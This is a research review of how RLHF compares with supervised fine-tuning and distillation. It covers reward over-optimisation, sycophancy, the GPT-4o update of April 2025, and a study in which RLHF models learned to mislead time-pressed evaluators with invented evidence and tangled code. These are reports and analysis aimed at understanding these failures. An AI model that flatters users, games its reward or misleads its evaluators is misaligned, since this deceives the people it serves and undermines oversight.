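A model can't improve just by training on whatever it writes. If every response earns the same reward, the reinforcement learning update averages out to zero, as Swamy and colleagues note. Ordinary fine-tuning can even make the model worse. Kevin Lu reports in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) that Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions after fine-tuning on its own unfiltered responses. Lu thinks this probably happens because each batch of samples differs slightly from the model's usual output, so the first updates change the model a little and the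 remaining samples no longer quite match what it would write.

On-policy distillation is a counterpart of DAgger in which a teacher model evaluates the text the student writes. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) tested it on T5, a family of Google models, using a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with between 77 million and 800 million. All the students had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and no human rated their outputs in the experiment. The usual forms of distillation train the student on fixed texts, written by people or by the teacher. Averaged over the student sizes, training on the student's own text improved summarising 2.1 times as much as those methods did, translation 1.7 times as much and arithmetic 1.9 times as much.

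Lu tried the method on a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base. After fine-tuning on 400,000 examples, the model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 training steps. Lu estimates that reaching 70% with more supervised fine-tuning would have taken about 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation. Alibaba's Qwen team had reported that, from the same starting model, distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920.

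Both methods in the Qwen comparison train the student on its own text, so the difference must come from the feedback. Lu examined this more directly by training a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then using it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. A model evidently learns much faster from a score for each token than from one score for the whole answer, although the copy only had to learn a strategy that reinforcement learning had already found.

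One of Lu's examples shows a limit of the teacher's feedback. The correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan was zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities heavily penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed from what the student had already written. In this case the training discouraged the original mistake but did not teach the student to recover from it.

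Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have adopted on-policy distillation. According to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of their work, they also found that feedback on single tokens can be fragile in long tasks, where drift should matter most. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the method works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student hasn't already learned.

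### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

A still simpler method has the model answer questions, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the model on the rest. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this supervised update is the same as a reinforcement learning update when good answers earn a reward of 1, bad ones earn 0, and the algorithm has no baseline or KL penalty.

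They used this to shorten the reasoning of models that could already solve many mathematics problems. A program kept only correct answers of at most 3,500 tokens. The average output length of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy across five tests rose from 59.0% to 59.9%.

Zhao and colleagues then repeated the training on a larger model, which wrote enough answers for about 50 steps at once instead of new ones at every step. The filter was the same, but the answers became only a little shorter and accuracy fell substantially. Since the model wrote the training text in both cases, the comparison shows that the text must also be recent. This agrees with Lu's account of why fine-tuning on a fixed set of the model's own responses goes wrong. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about human ratings, because an automatic check selected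 the answers and the task was to shorten solutions the model could already find.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card version of the Game of 24, the jack, queen and king counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images. The table gives performance under the new rules, in per cent.

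| Task | Before this training | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The collapse after SFT is striking, but a program supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, so the result is about verifiable rewards rather than human ratings. Chu and colleagues also found that the model needed some SFT before reinforcement learning to give its answers a stable format.

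*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the failure to the training prompts. It used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. Models trained on Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" failed when new instructions told them to use numbers. But when Lin and colleagues scored the models' answers to the new instructions by the old commands, success was nearly as high as on the original puzzles. The models could still solve Sokoban, but they were ignoring the instructions, which had never varied in training.

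When Lin and colleagues replaced the commands with random words in each training example, SFT did much better on new instructions. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped with larger puzzles. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. The original failure was therefore largely due to too little variety in the training prompts.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at the amount of training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning, where reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. But reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, whereas SFT usually gets one correct solution. When they gave SFT the same number of attempts, about 138,000 in all, it generalised about as well. Roughly 98,000 of those attempts had wrong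 final answers, and including them helped, perhaps because they contained correct steps. SFT on a mixture of 90% solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model did better than reinforcement learning.

These results weaken the claim that SFT can only memorise. But in both studies the best examples came at least partly from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT was passing on solutions that reinforcement learning had found. Hou and colleagues also found that, with one solution per problem, examples from the tuned version of the same model generalised better than examples from the stronger model, which suggests that familiar text is easier to learn from.

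Some of the scores probably reflect formatting as well as reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model scored 1.1% after SFT on the stronger model's solutions. Guessing would score about 10%, so the model must often have failed to answer in the required format.

### Forgetting

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many of these comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it applies new ones more widely. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger for retention. Lin and colleagues report that *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) found that models learning a new task forget less under reinforcement learning than under SFT, because training on their own outputs keeps them closer to where they started.

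A possible reason is that SFT pulls hard towards text the model would hardly ever write, whereas reinforcement learning mostly adjusts text the model already writes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an odd reward. The model gets no reward unless it reproduces the example exactly, and the reward for doing so is one divided by the probability it gave to that example. An example with a probability of one in a million therefore gets a reward of a million.

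In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with SFT for 5,000 steps. Its score on the MATH test rose from 48.1% to 62.4%, but its score on a set of science questions fell from 66.9% to 45.2%. They then tried to get the benefit of training on familiar text without any rewards. They saved ten versions of the model during training, used each one to answer the training questions, and trained a fresh copy on a mixture of those answers and the original solutions. The new model scored 62.8% on MATH and lost less of its earlier ability than the model trained with ordinary SFT, although reinforcement learning still preserved it best.

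In the experiments by Chu, Lin, Hou, Khan and their colleagues, reinforcement learning used automatically checked answers. The reduced forgetting should carry over to RLHF, because it depends on training the model on text it was already likely to write, however that text is scored. The better generalisation is less certain to carry over, because a reward model, unlike an automatic check, can become unreliable on new kinds of output.

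## What has RLHF been shown to repair?

People usually prefer a model's answers after RLHF to its answers after supervised fine-tuning alone, and this preference can extend to instructions unlike those in training. It is much less certain that reduced drift is the reason. The best-known studies mainly measured raters' choices between answers, which also reflect tone, length and whether the answer did what the user asked. RLHF also makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, and it may make the model's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers are right.

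### Overall preference

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) was an early large test of RLHF, using summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on summaries the posters had written, collected about 65,000 human comparisons, and then applied RLHF with a KL penalty. The comparisons took labellers thousands of hours. Labellers agreed with the researchers' choices 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers.

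Labellers preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Summaries indistinguishable from the human-written ones would score 50%, so RLHF did more than make the model better at imitating them. Some of the gain came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters about 65% of the time.

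Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why imitation might fall short. It penalises an unusual synonym as readily as an invented fact, it copies bad summaries along with good ones, and it leaves the model in unfamiliar contexts when it generates text. Only the third is exposure bias, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. But the summaries were at most 48 tokens long, which leaves little room for drift, so the other two probably explain most of the gain. The summaries improved most in how much of the post's important information they covered, which also has little to do with drift. Stiennon and colleagues also couldn't afford to collect a comparable number of high-quality human demonstrations, so more imitation might have narrowed the gap.

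*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to a much wider range of requests and produced InstructGPT. About 40 contract labellers wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. Any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter supervised model 73% of the time, and labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

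The contractors also marked invented content in tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising. InstructGPT models invented something in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 had received neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF, so this comparison doesn't show what RLHF added. A chart in the InstructGPT paper shows the supervised models inventing content less often than the RLHF models, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). Another reader replied that the chart pools models of different sizes and that the difference appears only in the largest. Either way, imitation of good examples seems to have produced much of the improvement.

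Of these measures, invented content is most closely related to drift, since one false statement can lead to another. But the contractors gave each answer a single yes or no for invented content, which doesn't show whether a later invention followed from an earlier one. Ratings of whether an answer suits a customer assistant or keeps to a requested length mostly measure helpfulness and style.

### Unfamiliar prompts

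A drifting model's own output leads it into unfamiliar contexts. Researchers can more easily test a model on unfamiliar prompts, which is a related but different problem. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, using models based on LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta. They compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling, in which the supervised model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks one. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

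The summarising models were trained on Reddit posts and also tested on news articles. The instruction-following models were tested on two new sets of prompts. AlpacaEval collects requests from several public datasets, and each prompt in Sequential Instructions asks for several steps that often build on one another.

| Test on unfamiliar prompts | Methods, best first | Drop from familiar prompts |
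|---|---|---|
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

RLHF gave better answers than SFT on every test, but the hardest test was the only one where its performance clearly dropped less than SFT's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may be why people find RLHF models so much better in practice, where prompts often differ from those in training.

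Best-of-16 leaves the language model unchanged. The model makes as many mistakes as before, and the reward model is used to discard the worst answers. On summaries this was enough to beat RLHF, so a large improvement in quality doesn't require the model to learn to recover from its mistakes. The reward model also transferred well from Reddit posts to news. It matched human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news, where people agree less with one another.

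Sequential Instructions comes closest to a test of drift, because a mistake in the first step can spoil the later ones. RLHF beat best-of-16 there, which suggests that training improved the answers in a way that picking the best of 16 samples could not. But GPT-4 judged each answer only as a whole, so the scores don't show whether the RLHF model made fewer early mistakes, recovered from more of them or remembered to complete every step.

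### Loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues also had each summarising model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post used fewer distinct phrases and were much closer in meaning than after SFT. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike, which is consistent with the suspicion that RLHF pushes models towards a particular style whatever the prompt. Best-of-16 did not have this effect on the first two measures, so the reward model's scoring alone can't explain it.

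When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, the summaries became worse and less varied. This is puzzling because a strong enough penalty should return the model to its starting version and restore its variety. They found no meaningful differences for the instruction-following models, perhaps because the measures they used suit short texts.

Some narrowing follows from the RLHF objective. Suppose 55% of raters prefer one of two answers and the starting model gives both equally often. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that majority into a score gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)\approx0.2$. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the best policy favours the first answer by a factor of $e^{0.2/0.05}\approx55$. It gives that answer about 98% of the time, although nearly half the raters preferred the other.

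Training can weaken a model's ability to take a particular view on request, as well as its habit of giving varied answers. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained separate copies of a model towards each side of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the group and one that favours the individual. The trained side soon dominated each copy's answers, including on topics absent from training and in replies written in its own words. With more training, the model also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. In most of these failures, it could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and extra training on identifying it restored much of the lost ability.

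The damage also occurs without human ratings. Dierking and colleagues constructed the preferences themselves, and SFT, DPO and RLHF all had the same effect. In their RLHF and DPO runs, a weaker KL penalty made models harder to steer, as expected from the formula. Unlike Kirk and colleagues, they could calculate the RLHF objective exactly, because each question had only two allowed answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on variety, depending on whether researchers measure it in next-token predictions or in finished text.

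Less varied text doesn't necessarily drift less. A model that seldom picks an improbable token has fewer chances to drift, but GPT-2 accumulated more excess error when it always took the most probable token than when it sampled.

### Invented answers and admitted doubt

Imitation may also teach a model to invent facts, even when its answer so far contains no mistakes. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. Suppose a fine-tuning example asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and gives the answer "Solo". If the model learned the title in pretraining, the example teaches it to answer from what it has learned, but if it didn't, the example teaches it to produce a plausible title anyway. The people who write the examples don't know which facts the model has learned.

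An earlier forum post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, makes the same point about confidence. A model that copies a well-informed person asks for help as rarely as that person does and guesses at what it doesn't know.

Schulman proposed that imitation can teach a model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so, because the rewards depend on whether the model's own answers are right. Goldberg adds that a model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so some supervised examples have to come first. The reward should then be high for a correct answer, fairly low for admitting ignorance and strongly negative for a wrong answer.

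Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. If the model's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average, so it pays only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c=3$, the model should answer only when its guess is more than 75% likely to be right. With $c=0$, it should always guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models use $c=0$. They award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so developers who optimise for high scores end up with models that guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

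This is compatible with Schulman's argument, which is about what reinforcement learning could teach with a suitable reward. But the comparisons used in ordinary RLHF don't provide Goldberg's scale. Schulman noted this limit of OpenAI's reward model, and added that labellers often lacked the information to check a claim.

Kalai and colleagues also offer a different account of where invention begins. They show that a model fitted to text will make errors even if the text contains none. Their proof compares writing a valid answer with the easier task of recognising one, when half the candidates are valid and half are random errors. Roughly,

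$$\text{error rate in writing}\;\gtrsim\;2\times\text{error rate in recognising}$$

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't recognise a correct one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This argument doesn't depend on the model producing text one token at a time, so a model would invent birthdays even without drift, though drift may add further errors.

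#### Does fine-tuning teach a habit of inventing?

Experiments support part of Schulman's argument. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models are slow to learn fine-tuning examples containing new facts, and that as they learn them, their tendency to give false answers rises in proportion.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these test facts reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy held steady.

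How much the model forgot depended heavily on what the new facts were about, which would be surprising if the examples had taught a general habit of answering without knowledge. After the model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random strings of characters replaced the invented names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly interfere with similar facts already in the model.

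That is good evidence against Schulman's explanation of the measured errors, which were wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. He was mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer, and a learned habit of guessing might still matter for those.

Kaplan and colleagues also largely prevented the forgetting without any ratings. They penalised the model for moving away from an early fine-tuned version of itself, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. Accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new ones. Where an RLHF model forgets less than an SFT model, the penalty may explain some of the improvement attributed to the ratings.

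### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), pretrained models are often well calibrated but may stop being so after RLHF, because the training skews their probabilities towards the more likely answers.

The RLHF objective explains how this could happen. Suppose a model gives 70% to its favoured answer on each of ten questions and is right on seven. If the reward model always scores the favoured answer one point higher than the alternatives, training with $\beta=0.5$ raises that answer's probability to about 95%. The model is still right on only seven questions, but its probabilities now partly reflect the reward model's preferences.

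Rewards can also improve calibration if developers design them for that purpose. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse. They then had the model state its confidence and added a score to the reward that is highest on average when the stated confidence is accurate. This improved accuracy and calibration. The result supports Schulman's idea that reinforcement learning can teach a model when to express doubt, but the method relied on checking answers against the truth, which a rater often can't do.

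### Snowballing and repetition

A model that makes a mistake and then defends it is a more direct sign of drift. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false explanation for it. When shown the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%, though neither had caught these errors while continuing from the wrong answer.

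OpenAI had trained both models with human feedback, so RLHF evidently hadn't eliminated snowballing. It may have reduced the problem, but testing that would require a comparison with the same models without RLHF. RLHF's effect on repetition is also hard to judge from existing measures. Kirk and colleagues counted distinct phrases, but that count falls both when a summary repeats itself and when separate summaries resemble one another.

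A cleaner test would apply RLHF to a copy of a supervised model, plant the same mistakes in both models' contexts and compare how often each made another. Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task would suit this test, but they did not compare such a pair, even among thinking models. Stiennon, Ouyang, Kirk and their colleagues compared supervised and RLHF models, but not after planted mistakes. The case that human ratings correct drift therefore rests largely on overall preference scores, which would also rise if the model drifted just as often but wrote more helpful answers when it did not drift.

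## Which errors do human ratings miss or encourage?

Human ratings miss errors that raters lack the time or knowledge to notice, and they encourage errors that raters like, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Both problems occur even on everyday prompts, where developers have plenty of comparisons. The reward model adds its own errors because it only estimates what raters would choose. Overall preference scores can hide all of these problems because the scores come from the same kind of judgement.

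### Reward over-optimisation

In reward over-optimisation, a language model trains against a reward model for so long that the reward model's scores for its answers keep rising while their quality falls. Tracking this with human raters would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth.

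The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. The gold score was not used in this optimisation, so they could use it to check whether the responses were really improving.

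They improved at first and then got worse, while the small reward model's score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

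Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With the illustrative values $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the peak is about 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20. By a divergence of 64 the score has fallen to about 1.3, and by 148 the model scores no better than it did before this training.

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to reward-model errors that grow as responses become less like those in the comparisons. If the longer answer was better in every comparison, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the reward model can't easily explain the decline, because it would make the real gains smaller than the score suggests but, under their assumptions, would not make quality fall.

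Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In these experiments, the KL penalty could keep a model from going past the peak gold score, but it did not raise the peak. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty made the model stop moving sooner, much as ending the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

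Fresh comparisons should help more. If developers split the same distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each, the formula predicts a gain of $b\,d\ln k$. In the example above, two rounds would raise the score at $d=4.5$ from 1.8 to about 3.0. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

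The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out mistakes by raters. Gao and colleagues mention an example of such mistakes from Christiano and colleagues, in which a simulated robot hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The reward model had estimated the raters' choices well enough, but the raters had mistaken the appearance of a grasp for a real one.

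### What raters reward

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

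To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 marked how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which response the rater had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on comparisons it had not been trained on, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

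Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters preferred, though not always the top one. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses, and this preference conflicts with the one for agreement only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to compare truthful responses with sycophantic ones, which argued persuasively for the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions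 got harder. Their mistakes probably came from being persuaded, and vanity can't explain them, because the workers were judging replies to a user's belief rather than their own.

During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to users' preferences and repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But using the same reward model to choose the best of 32 responses reduced some kinds of sycophancy. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so imitation must have contributed.

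*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Versions with only pretraining rarely dropped a correct answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained versions dropped high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. Some of the further-trained versions had received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, which suggests that the behavior can arise without human comparisons, though these may strengthen it.

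### How a small bias grows

The RLHF objective can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that endorse it. As before, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by a weight that depends on its reward, $e^{r/\beta}$, and then rescales. Write $m_1$ for the average weight of the agreeing responses and $m_0$ for that of the correcting ones. The share of agreeing responses changes by

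$$p'-p=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

so sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. In statistical terms, agreement and the weight have a positive covariance among the starting model's responses.

If 55% of raters prefer agreement, the Bradley–Terry formula gives agreement a score advantage of 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, training then raises a model's agreement rate from 30% to 76%. A model that starts at 1% rises only to about 7%, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the agreement rate $p$ is near zero. Knowledge that the model holds firmly before RLHF therefore gives some protection against this shift.

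When the KL penalty is strong, only average scores matter, but a weaker penalty gives more influence to a few exceptional responses. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 95% of agreeing responses score −1 and the other 5% are charming enough to score 2. Agreement scores lower on average, and training with $\beta=1$ reduces it. With $\beta=0.5$, the charming responses have enough influence that training increases agreement.

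The bias comes from raters' choices between responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user. Raters may prefer answers that support the user whichever side of a debate the user takes, and a reward model can then learn that agreement is good in general. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. This conjecture bears on the unsettled question of whether one person should do both jobs.

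To see how often reward models favour agreement, researchers took a set of questions that each contained a user's mistake. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger sample made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. This may be why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects.

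#### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example with a gap of 0.2, the penalty is 0.2, and the model goes back to agreeing 30% of the time. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy of all those that agree no more often than the starting model. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs.

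This remedy only stops training from making sycophancy worse, so a model that was already sycophantic after imitation stays that way. The remedy also requires a detector that can recognise when a user is wrong and when a response agrees with them, which is hard because people often agree through emphasis or omission. A language model trained against the detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, just as it can exploit a reward model. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a cruder version reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ sampling.

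### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

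The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

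Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Staff who tried the model did not name sycophancy as a problem, but some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

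The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win. The case also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since the users who clicked the buttons were rating answers to their own messages. Paid raters who compare two answers to a stranger's question may be less easily flattered. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

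### Raters short of time

Raters can also approve wrong answers that don't flatter anyone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

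Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models. One was fitted to people's judgements of answers to such questions, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
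|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few tests evaluators tried. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before RLHF, so they had not become careless.

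#### A failed replication

The result has become a standard example of RLHF going wrong, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems with its training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software cut the reading passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all, so they could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Since the language model could seldom find the right answer, persuasive writing was almost the only thing left to reward.

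Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In another run, they kept their other changes but again cut the language model's passages short and gave the reward model none. The language model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, for which the software had cut off roughly a third of the problems.

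The original team replies in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They point out that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and explain that they withheld the passage on purpose to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document.

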